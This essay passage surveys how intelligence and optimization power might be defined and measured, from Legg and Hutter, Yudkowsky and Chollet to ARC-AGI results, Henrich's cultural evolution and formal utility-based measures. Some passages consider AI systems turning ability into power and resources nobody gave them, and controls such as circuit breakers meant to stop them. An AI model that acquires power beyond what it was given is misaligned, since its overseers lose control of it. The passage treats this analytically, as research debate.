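Yudkowsky argues in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that a measure of intelligence should count resources, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers. This only partly answers Legg and Hutter. Their measure doesn't penalize computation but does count turns, so an agent that needs a million trials to learn what a person learns in ten will miss many rewards along the way. Natural selection would probably score badly for this reason alone. Yudkowsky's argument works better against the lookup table, which has nothing to learn by trial and error because somebody else did all the work in advance.

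Both sides agree about what the rat can do, so no experiment can settle their disagreement. As with the antenna programs, the choice of definition depends on whether we want to know what a system achieves or how well it is designed.

Optimization power could be divided by something other than computation. The summary of Yudkowsky's definition in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* also mentions the amount of optimization that had already gone into the system. Chollet's definition similarly adjusts for what a system knew at the start.

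### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can make a system more skilled in two ways without making it more intelligent. They can build their own knowledge into the system, as Deep Blue's programmers did. In his view, such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. They can also supply more training data. He imagines a program that stores an enormous number of situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without being any better prepared for the next game. This program is much like the lookup table that scores almost as high as AIXI.

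His main example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. This is good evidence that great skill can be brittle, but one example isn't enough to conclude that training on large amounts of data always produces brittle skill.

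His formula has this structure:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Value is how much we care about a task, and skill is how well the system must learn to do it. The other terms are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task that well. Priors are the share of this program that the system's starting knowledge supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing when we combine the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that does perfectly in training. Chollet averages over the different ways training might go, and those in which the system never reaches the required skill add nothing to its score.

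Suppose the shortest good program for some task is 100 bits long. Three systems learn to do the task equally well, and we set the task's value and each system's skill at 1.

| System | Known at the start | Received in training | Still missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 bits | 40 bits | 50 bits | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 10 bits | 70 bits, with repeats | 50 bits | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.63 |
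| Preloaded system | 80 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 |

The slow learner needs some of the information more than once, and the formula counts it each time. The preloaded system needs the least training but gets the lowest score, because its developers built in most of what it needs.

This formula doesn't account for computation, although people often say that more computation can also increase skill. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as further factors that others may want to add.

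He is also wary of the Occam's razor that Legg and Hutter build into their weights. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 marked false and one at 0.15 marked true. The simplest rule is that everything above zero is true. If the next point, at −0.1, is also true, this rule gets it wrong. A program that stores both points and copies the mark of the nearer one gets it right, although it is longer. Chollet picked the third point to make the simple rule fail, but the example shows why information that looks useless now may be worth remembering.

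Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. He thinks it is a mistake to measure all possible minds on a single scale, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. He therefore wants to test AI systems on tasks that matter to people, and to compare their performance with people's. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes his definition but questions whether everything we call intelligence comes down to efficient learning. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

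### What the ARC tests have shown

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on shortest programs, which nobody can find in general, so he proposed a test to go with it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, resembles the pattern puzzles in intelligence tests. In each task, the solver sees a few example grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only the basic understanding of objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that people seem to be born with, not language or school knowledge. The test is now called ARC-AGI, for artificial general intelligence, and has had three versions.

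AI systems have almost mastered the first version. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified the result. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The survey presents this as support for Chollet, but cost per task mostly reflects computation, which his formula leaves out.

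According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the second version was a response to systems that had beaten the first by using more computation. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version's private tasks, which people find easy.

The third version, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, puts a system in environments it has never seen and counts the actions it takes to solve each one. To beat the test, the system must take no more actions than people do, on average. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading AI system scored below 1%.

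Those launch scores support Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to learn, because skill at one kind of puzzle barely helped with a new kind. The best score, 0.37%, went to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had nearly mastered the benchmark's first version.

The high scores on the first version are harder to interpret. The systems that achieved them may be better at learning than earlier ones, which would make them more intelligent by Chollet's definition. That would count against his view in 2019 that the deep learning systems of the time, which learn from data with large neural networks, could handle only situations close to their training, though he allowed that later methods might do better. But developers may also have trained the systems on many similar puzzles, in which case part of the score comes from experience rather than better learning. We can't tell these cases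 apart from the scores, because the test measures a system's answers and not what it learned beforehand. Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people are born with. The same concern applies to language models, which have learned from a very large body of text before they attempt any puzzle.

High scores therefore don't refute the definition, but they may not measure what the formula defines. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the number of actions as a summary of data, time, computation and risk, but that number doesn't show how much a system computed between actions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Chollet himself wanted evidence of how well benchmarks predict success at real tasks. This objection would be much weaker if systems with high ARC-AGI-3 scores also needed little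 practice to learn unfamiliar jobs unlike the puzzles.

### One system on twice the hardware

Suppose the owner of the quick learner in the table doubles its hardware, and the system is learning a game with a weight of 1/8 in Legg and Hutter's sum. On the old computer it earned a reward of 0.60, which was worth 10 bits of optimization power. On the new one it earns 0.66, worth 11 bits. The owner could have achieved this by letting the system think longer before each move, or by giving it more practice beforehand, so that training supplied 80 bits of the 100-bit program instead of 40. If we use the reward as the measure of skill, the definitions give these results:

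| Measure | Old hardware | Doubled, more thinking | Doubled, more practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power (Yudkowsky) | 10 bits | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| Optimization power per unit of computation (Yudkowsky) | 10 bits | 5.5 bits | 5.5 bits |
| Game's share of universal intelligence | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Game's score for efficient learning | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

Whether the owner uses the hardware for longer thinking or for extra practice, the system becomes slightly more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure, but much less intelligent if we divide by computation. By Chollet's measure, the result depends on the use. Longer thinking raises the score because the system gets more skill out of the same experience. With extra practice, only 10 bits of the program are still missing, so the score falls to 0.66 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.07, although the system plays better than before.

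The owner might also use the new hardware to make the same moves in half the time. The system would then achieve twice as much per second, but its score would stay the same on Legg and Hutter's measure and on Chollet's, because neither formula includes elapsed time. A faster system scores higher on these measures only if the task has a time limit, for instance because every second counts as a turn.

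## The view that power comes from knowledge, tools and institutions

Some of the largest differences in what people can achieve have little to do with their intelligence. A president can send an army abroad, but loses that power on leaving office without becoming any less intelligent. Critics of Yudkowsky's account conclude that the ability to reshape the world comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. If they are right, a much more intelligent machine would gain less power than its intelligence suggests.

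### The idiot king

In a 2008 comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, later pointed out that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He didn't regard this as a defect, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion, also applied the score to a whole system, including its hardware and whatever power it has available.

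Under Sotala's distinction, the king's army and treasury add to his optimization power but not to his intelligence. But Sotala also counts the ability to obtain more allies and resources, which complicates the division because a clever peasant may become king. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits of optimization power. His full definition divides by resources, which lowers the king's score, but the obedience of the king's subjects is much harder to measure than his gold.

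One could try to separate the two by having people change places. Suppose a dull person and a brilliant one each spend a year in a cottage and a year on the throne, with these results:

| | In the cottage | On the throne |
|---|---|---|
| Dull person | 2 bits | 20 bits |
| Brilliant person | 5 bits | 30 bits |

The throne adds more bits than brilliance in every comparison. But brilliance adds 3 bits in the cottage and 10 on the throne, so no single number says how many of the brilliant ruler's 30 bits come from the brain. Dividing the credit for human achievements between brains and culture raises the same problem.

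Another reader of Yudkowsky's post described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone who buys a new iPhone uses the work of the engineers who designed it. By this argument, the king's power still comes from intelligence, but mostly that of his masons, generals and tax collectors.

Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, gives a modern version of the idiot king in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. In his view, Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate. He argues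 that games such as Go mislead us about this because their designers removed everything except strategic reasoning.

This objection works against a definition based only on what someone has achieved, but less well against Legg and Hutter's, which averages performance over a huge range of environments. In almost all of them, Trump wouldn't be president and nobody would have a reason to obey him.

Patel also points out that physicists don't run the world. One of his readers replied that this shows only that other traits matter too, such as charisma, the desire for power and a tolerance for risk. The reader also asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader's logic is right, because when success depends on several traits, the most successful people will rarely be the best at any one of them, even if all the traits are important.

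Patel's stronger argument is about groups. Richard Trevithick, who built early high-pressure steam engines, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and acquired a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with success among nations. Researchers dispute the quality of national IQ data, and wealth and schooling also raise test scores, so this correlation is weak evidence that higher IQ makes nations succeed. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, accepted the point about groups but drew a less comforting conclusion, that communities with more collective intelligence generally get their way at the expense of others.

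### What people inherit

The strongest evidence for the critics' view comes from anthropology. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich argues that our species owes its dominance to cumulative culture, which is know-how that grows over generations. People learn from their elders and occasionally improve on what they learned, until the group has techniques that no individual could have invented in a lifetime. Henrich imagines dropping fifty office workers and fifty capuchin monkeys into an African forest without equipment, and doubts that more people than monkeys would survive two years.

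Rough versions of this experiment have happened in history. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned from them that nardoo, a fern, was edible, and began to gather and grind it themselves. They grew weaker even though they ate plenty of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had apparently skipped steps in the traditional preparation that make it safer. Burke and Wills died, but John King, the third man in the party, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

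Henrich's example of manioc, a root crop, shows why a clever individual can't easily replace such knowledge. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people slowly. Tukanoan women in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, and leave part of it to stand for days before they bake it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so an intelligent newcomer would see no reason to do the rest. Because the harm would appear only years later, people who copy their elders do better here than people who rely on their own reasoning.

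In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich modeled how a group can keep or lose a skill. In every generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls below the model and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 7 times β, skill improves only in groups of more than about 600 learners. In a smaller group the best copy is usually worse than the original, so the skill decays even though nobody has become less intelligent.

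Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, and whose inhabitants later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. But Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016) that the archaeological and ethnographic records don't support the link with population. The case for inherited know-how doesn't depend on this dispute, because Burke and Wills lacked the knowledge regardless of how it had arisen.

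### Small children and apes

Henrich also relies on an experiment that compared apes with children too young for school to have made much difference. Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on all the tests, but if people have a special talent for learning from others, the children should have done better mainly on the social ones.

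Ten of the sixteen tasks were about the physical world. The participants had to keep track of a hidden reward when the experimenter moved it, choose the larger of two quantities, or use a stick to reach something. The other six were social and included following someone's gaze, understanding a gesture that showed where a reward was, and getting a reward out of a tube after watching an adult do it.

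| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

The children did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks, even though their brains were already more than twice as large. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger brain is better at everything.

Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the comparison was unfair. Humans tested both groups, so only the children were tested by their own species, and they also had a parent nearby. This may explain part of the gap on social tasks, but not the tie on physical tasks, because fairer conditions could only have helped the apes.

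A bigger limitation is that the children were only two and a half. They had years of mental growth ahead, and an adult would easily beat a chimpanzee at reasoning about tools and quantities. Some of this later advantage comes from culture, but we can't learn how much from a test of toddlers. The experiment supports the claim that people start with an unusual ability to learn from others, but it doesn't show that adults have no other mental advantage.

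### AI as another tool of civilization

In 2017, Chollet applied this kind of reasoning to AI in an essay called *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that most of our intelligence is in our civilization, which includes books, computers, language and other people, rather than in our brains. He also argued that a brain is adapted to a particular body and way of life, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not learn to control the arms in time to survive. He added that most people with exceptionally high IQs lead ordinary lives, which would be surprising if intelligence alone were enough to change the world. In his view, civilization improves itself as a whole, and a brilliant AI system would contribute to this process but couldn't outpace it.

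Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, develop the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They propose talking about capability and power instead of "intelligence", and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. We differ little biologically from our distant ancestors, but we can alter the planet's climate and they couldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that technology made the difference, and that modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had none.

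Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI, whereas Yudkowsky asks how it would do against people. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have it. Chess is an awkward case for this view, because a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than let it choose every move. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed and think few real tasks are like chess. In nuclear reactors, for example, narrow automatic systems handle the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

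They make a testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits everyone's accuracy, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't think the prediction about persuasion can be tested by asking whether people believe a claim, which requires no sacrifice, or whether they will give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

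The distinction also affects what they would do about dangerous AI. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can control whether capability turns into power. A company can give a system access only to what it needs for a task, audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They contrast this with the view that very capable systems will gain power whatever we do, so our only hope is to give them the right goals. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could still differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

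The historical argument also doesn't show what would happen if human brains changed. They have changed little over the past 10,000 years while human power has grown enormously, so the growth must have come mostly from culture. But a farmer who sows the same seed in ten fields will find that all the differences in yield come from the soil, and won't learn what a better seed could do. Sotala draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He describes new technology and forms of organization as a kind of self-improvement that was limited because the core of the brain stayed the same. An AI system might be able to change its core as well.

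### Minds that can build a culture

The obvious reply to Henrich and Chollet is that culture needs minds that can create it and take it up. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. She learned to respond to dozens of spoken phrases but never said a word. Later projects taught chimpanzees signs and numerals, but none of the animals learned anything close to what a ten-year-old child knows. Living among humans was not enough for Gua because she had a chimpanzee's brain, and Burke and Wills failed despite their human brains because they lacked the local culture. Both are needed, just as the highest score in the table of kings and peasants requires both brilliance and a throne.

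The size of the human brain suggests that better thinking was useful to our ancestors. According to Yudkowsky, our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. If better thinking had soon stopped helping, each improvement in the brain's efficiency would have led to a smaller brain that used less energy, but the brain grew. Henrich can accept this and add that a large brain was useful because there was so much know-how to learn, so brain size doesn't show how much of human power comes from thinking ability and how much from accumulated know-how.

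Yudkowsky took the problem seriously in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but humans are also far more numerous and communicate far better. He compares explaining this advantage to dividing up an investment portfolio's 20% return, where the more that came from the stocks, the less can have come from the bonds. If most of the human advantage comes from language and writing, less of it comes from better brains, and a machine with a still better brain may not gain a similar advantage over us. The ability to accumulate knowledge would then be a gain that a species makes only once.

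He then argues against himself. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, they would probably never understand linear algebra, so communication can't fully explain human abilities. But no single human brain discovered and harnessed electricity. Perhaps humans have barely crossed the threshold of sharing knowledge, since we can't copy a complete skill into someone else's head, as AI systems might. Even so, crossing that threshold could be worth far more than all later improvements.

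A small calculation shows how that could be. Suppose each person can draw on one unit of their own work plus a fixed share of everyone else's. In a population of 100 million, each person has 1 unit if nobody shares and about a million if everyone shares 1%. Raising the share from 1% to 99% multiplies that by only 99. A group of 1,000 people who share 1% have about 11 units each, which is more than each person has in the population of 100 million that shares nothing. If the 1,000 share everything, they have 1,000 units each, still far fewer than the million each person has when 100 million share 1%. On these assumptions, a few AI systems with perfect communication would have far less work to draw on than humanity does.

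Yudkowsky doubts that the great gain came from crossing a single threshold, because the printing press seems to have brought civilization larger returns than speech or writing had.

Yudkowsky also considers a threshold of generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there are no superintelligences. The idea resembles a thesis in computer science that one sufficiently general computer can imitate any other. With endless paper and patience, a person who can't understand linear algebra could work through a program that simulates the mathematician John von Neumann, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra. Yudkowsky concludes that if there is a threshold beyond which a mind can quickly find a good way to represent almost any solvable problem, people haven't reached it.

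He readily accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but he finds it hard to believe that such a young species is already 99% of the way over one rather than 10% or 0.03%. He is also extremely skeptical that no large thresholds lie ahead. He admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute this judgment of plausibility. It counters the claim that the importance of culture proves better minds would add little, but it doesn't show that they would add a lot.

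### A contest between equals

History can't settle the matter because brains stayed much the same while culture changed. With AI systems, researchers can vary ability while holding resources fixed. A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which is left at the end. The commenter noted that this measures something only if the ranking is robust, meaning that closely ranked optimizers may beat each other by luck, but a much higher-ranked one should nearly always win.

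In a practical version, two AI systems of different ability could each run a business for a year with the same money, computing power, tools, information and legal standing. The setting must be open enough for the systems to find customers, hire people and try strategies nobody planned for, because otherwise the contest would be another game of the kind Patel distrusts. The organizers would then repeat the contest, giving the weaker system two, ten and a hundred times the budget.

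If doubling the budget makes up for a large difference in ability, power lies mostly in resources, as Hanson's question suggests. If even a hundredfold budget isn't enough, Yudkowsky's account looks better. A further round could pit the stronger system against trained people using ordinary software and narrow AI tools, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor consider decisive.

The contest would also need to last long enough for a gap to appear, because in the first month two firms with equal budgets might do about equally well whoever runs them. If ability can be turned into money, allies and trust, the gap should widen each month, and the stronger system would end up with resources that nobody gave it. If customers, banks and courts decide who gets those things mostly on grounds other than ability, the gap should stay small. Trust would be the hardest to equalize, because people may refuse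 to deal with one of the systems for reasons unrelated to its performance.

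## Whether optimization power can be measured

A contest between two AI systems would show which one steers better without putting a number on either. Yudkowsky's count in bits would give a number, but he concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that nobody will be able to calculate it exactly for the vast majority of real problems. He regards the count as a gold standard, like the rules for updating beliefs on evidence, which nobody can follow exactly but which describe what practical methods try to approximate. Such a standard can still be useful. It would be a worse problem if the number were arbitrary, so that two careful people could measure the same agent and get very different answers.

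### The size of the outcome space

Tim Tyler, a persistent critic in the comments on Yudkowsky's posts, objected that the score mostly reflects the size of the problem. For example, finding the smallest prime number above a million scores about 30 bits if the search range ends at a billion and about 40 if it ends at a trillion, even though the answer is the same.

Stuart Armstrong made the example even simpler. An agent that wants the smallest possible number controls a printer, so it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, 0 is the best of 10¹⁰ possible numbers, and printing it counts as about 33 bits of optimization. With room for twenty digits, printing the same 0 counts as about 66 bits, because there are many more worse outcomes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that if the list of outcomes also included a vast number of ways to break the laws of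 physics, all ranked at the bottom, every agent would look like a superb optimizer just because the laws still hold.

These scores come from treating all outcomes as equally likely. With realistic baseline probabilities, outcomes that break the laws of physics have zero probability and add nothing to anyone's score. In the printer example, the agent's score depends on what the printer would do if left alone. If it would print 0 anyway, the agent scores zero on either machine. If it would print random digits, the scores remain 33 and 66 bits, and a defender of the measure can answer that a 0 would be that much rarer on the bigger machine.

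Probabilities can also keep the score from changing when the options are grouped differently. *A universal score for optimizers* (2018) gives every action the same weight and scores a choice by the fraction of actions that would have done at least as well. One reader pointed out that merging similar actions changes this score. Suppose a menu offers one good dish and seven soups that a diner dislikes equally. Choosing the good dish scores 3 bits, but only 1 bit if the menu lists "soup" as a single item. If that single item is given a baseline probability of 7/8, the good dish still scores 3 bits.

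The same post describes a paradox about repetition. An agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that many points. Picking 8 is worth 1.7 bits, since three of the ten choices do at least as well. If the agent plays twice and picks 8 both times, only 15 of the 100 possible pairs do at least as well, so the result is worth 2.7 bits. The number of bits keeps rising with every further round, although the agent only repeats its first choice.

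Another reader suggested comparing the agent with randomly generated programs instead of random moves. "Always pick 9" is a short program. If a random program has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being this one, an agent that always picks 8 can score at most 12 bits, however long the game lasts. This baseline would also lower the score for printing ten million identical digits. But a program's probability depends on the programming language, just as Legg and Hutter's scores depend on the reference machine, so the objection now applies to the choice of baseline instead of the size of the outcome space.

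### Imagining the world without the agent

Armstrong noticed that a world without the agent is hard to define exactly, because a complete description of an outcome includes whether the agent is there. A tidy room with a robot in it isn't the same outcome as a tidy room without one. Somebody has to match worlds with the agent to worlds without it and decide which differences to ignore.

Abram Demski, in *Meaning & Agency* (2023), suspects that the procedure is circular. Writing an algorithm that forgets only the airport driver's planning would probably require an agent detector to identify what to forget. We could then use the count in bits to check that something we already regard as an agent steers well, but not to find agents.

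A more practical reply is to treat the baseline as the control group in an experiment. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a defender of the measure imagines a robot that tidies a room. The robot scores 11 bits if the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without it. An experimenter can avoid relying on imaginary worlds by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and recording what happens.

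The experiment shows that the robot makes a difference, but it is a poor way to measure the robot's score in bits. Someone who watched a few hundred rooms without the robot would probably never see one become tidy. They would need to watch around ten thousand to tell a chance of 1 in 2,048, which gives the robot a score of 11 bits, from a chance of one in a million, which gives it 20. The experiment isn't possible for a company or a government, since nobody can remove one and leave everything else as it was.

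Sampling on a computer has the same problem. If a million random tries fail to match an agent's result, we can be 95% confident that the result is worth at least about 18 bits, but we can't say how much more. A random player, for example, would almost never match a good chess program. *A universal score for optimizers* suggests using a better player to find strong strategies and then correcting for the bias this introduces, but that player must be at least about as good as the one we want to measure.

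One of Demski's readers finds it natural to set aside what is known about a single agent. To judge a friend's competence, this reader imagines what a typical person would do in the friend's place and measures the difference. This baseline is much easier to agree on than a world of random events. But it measures just competence relative to a typical person, so an agent that does only what a typical person does gets no credit for the enormous amount that a typical person can do.

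Demski proposes replacing the artificial baseline with a relation he calls endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about rain if, on learning that he gives it a 70% chance, she would give it the same chance. She sees him as pursuing a goal if she would copy his choices when pursuing that goal herself. She can use her actual beliefs about Bob without having to forget anything.

But endorsement is either yes or no, so Demski gets degrees by comparing advisers. If Alice still copies Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but wouldn't copy Bob after hearing Carol's, then Carol ranks higher. A reader showed that such rankings needn't be consistent. Suppose Bob and Carol each look at a hidden coin, and Bob reports it wrongly 25% of the time and Carol 1% of the time. Dan says only whether Carol got it wrong. Alice ranks Carol above Bob, and Bob above Dan, because she learns nothing about the coin from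 Dan alone. But she doesn't rank Carol above Dan, because whenever Dan says Carol is wrong, Alice does the opposite of what Carol says.

### What the ranking leaves out

Bits depend on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. Suppose there are three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, equally likely without the agent. A plan that guarantees the 3 scores 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least that good. A plan that leads to 0 or 4 on a coin toss scores either 0 or 1.58 bits, which averages 0.79. The gamble therefore scores higher, although its average utility is only 2 and the safe plan's is 3. Doing nothing also scores higher than the safe plan, because it yields 0, 0.58 or 1.58 bits with equal probability, which averages 0.72.

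Alex Altair, who has written a series of posts on optimization, doesn't consider this a defect, because he sees optimization as just movement up an ordering. In natural selection, mutations arise and some of the organisms die, but nothing weighs one gamble against another. Utilities matter only for agents, which have to choose between actions with uncertain results.

A reader of *A universal score for optimizers* gave a reason to care about stakes even when outcomes are certain. Suppose two agents each choose the middle one of three options, worth 0, 0.9 and 1 for one agent and 0, 0.1 and 1 for the other. Both get the same score because it depends only on how the options rank. But a small error of judgment could lead an agent to prefer 0.9 to 1, while it takes a large error to prefer 0.1 to 1. The size of an agent's mistakes is therefore evidence of how well it judges its options, and the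 ranking leaves that evidence out.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair the count by measuring utility from the worst outcome upward. It asks what share of the baseline's utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the 4 supplies four of the seven units, so achieving it is worth 0.81 bits. Now add a fourth outcome with a utility of minus a million and no chance of happening. The score for achieving the 4 rises to 1.58 bits, although nothing about the agent or its prospects has changed. (The post has the score falling toward zero. In fact the formula returns to Yudkowsky's count, because next to such a catastrophe the differences between 0, 3 and 4 hardly matter.)

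### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

Later in 2023, Matt MacDermott and colleagues asked what a measure would look like if it took utilities into account and still behaved like Shannon's measure of information. They wanted a score for an action, given the baseline, the probabilities that the action produces and a utility function. They set six formal conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
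- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change the score.
- An action that leaves average utility where it was scores zero.
- An action with higher average utility gets a higher score.
- Choosing between two actions at random earns the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

They added an informal condition that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should provide information that average utility doesn't.

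The six formal conditions turn out to force exactly that. By the averaging condition, an action's score is the average of separate scores for its possible outcomes. Those outcome scores must rank all gambles in the same order as the utilities do, since higher average utility always means a higher score. According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit. The outcome scores are therefore the utilities themselves on a new scale. The zero condition puts the zero point at the baseline's average, which leaves this formula:

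score = (average utility with the action − average utility of the baseline) ÷ unit

In the example, the baseline's average is 2.33. If the unit is the difference between the best and worst outcomes, the safe plan scores (3 − 2.33) ÷ 4 = 0.17 and the gamble scores (2 − 2.33) ÷ 4 = −0.08. This sensibly ranks the safe plan higher, but the measure is only average utility, shifted and rescaled.

The result doesn't prove that a good measure is impossible, because the conditions don't specify the unit. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had suggested measuring improvement in standard deviations of utility under the baseline. The safe plan then scores 0.39 and the gamble −0.20. This scale is reasonable for modest improvements but is not very informative about achievements as rare as the Toyota Corolla.

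Yudkowsky's own count satisfies the two conditions about changing the utility scale and the one about averaging, but fails the rest. As the gamble showed, it can give a higher score to a lower average utility, and it gives 0.72 bits, not zero, for doing nothing. It also isn't continuous. As the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 to 4, the score for achieving the best outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the two outcomes tie, then drops to 0.58.

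Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed giving up the averaging condition. His measure starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities away from the baseline, regardless of whether anyone likes the result. An action earns the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to reach the same average utility. Any further disturbance was wasted effort and earns nothing. To measure the disturbance, MacDermott and his colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. With p for the baseline and q for the new probabilities, it is

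D = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x) ÷ q(x))

The safe plan in the example raises average utility from 2.33 to 3 by ruling out two outcomes. Lowering the chance of the 0 from 1/3 to 1/6 and raising the chance of the 4 from 1/3 to 1/2 would have achieved the same average with a much smaller change. The divergence for this smaller change is (1 + 0 − 0.58) ÷ 3, or about 0.14 bits, which is the safe plan's score. An action that lowers average utility gets a negative score, whose size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline's average.

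| Measure | Do nothing | A sure 3 | Even gamble on 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's count | 0.72 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Standard deviations above the baseline | 0 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0 bits | 0.14 bits | −0.02 bits |

Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five conditions and still gives an answer in bits. But an action's score is no longer the average of scores for its outcomes, so we can't say how many bits a particular outcome is worth. An action that makes the best outcome certain also gets an infinite score, because the divergence becomes infinite when an action rules out any outcome that was possible before. Like Yudkowsky's count, the measure needs a baseline.

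### Strength as a setting

Some theorists don't measure optimization power at all but build it into their models as a parameter. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as a rule that takes a strength k, a value for each state of the world and a set of starting probabilities, and returns new probabilities. At strength 0 nothing changes. As k grows, the average value never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on states with values close to the highest possible. Their main example is the Boltzmann optimizer:

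new probability of x = p(x) × e^(k × g(x)) ÷ total

Here p(x) is the starting probability of state x, and g(x) is its value to the agent. The total is the same product summed over all states, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

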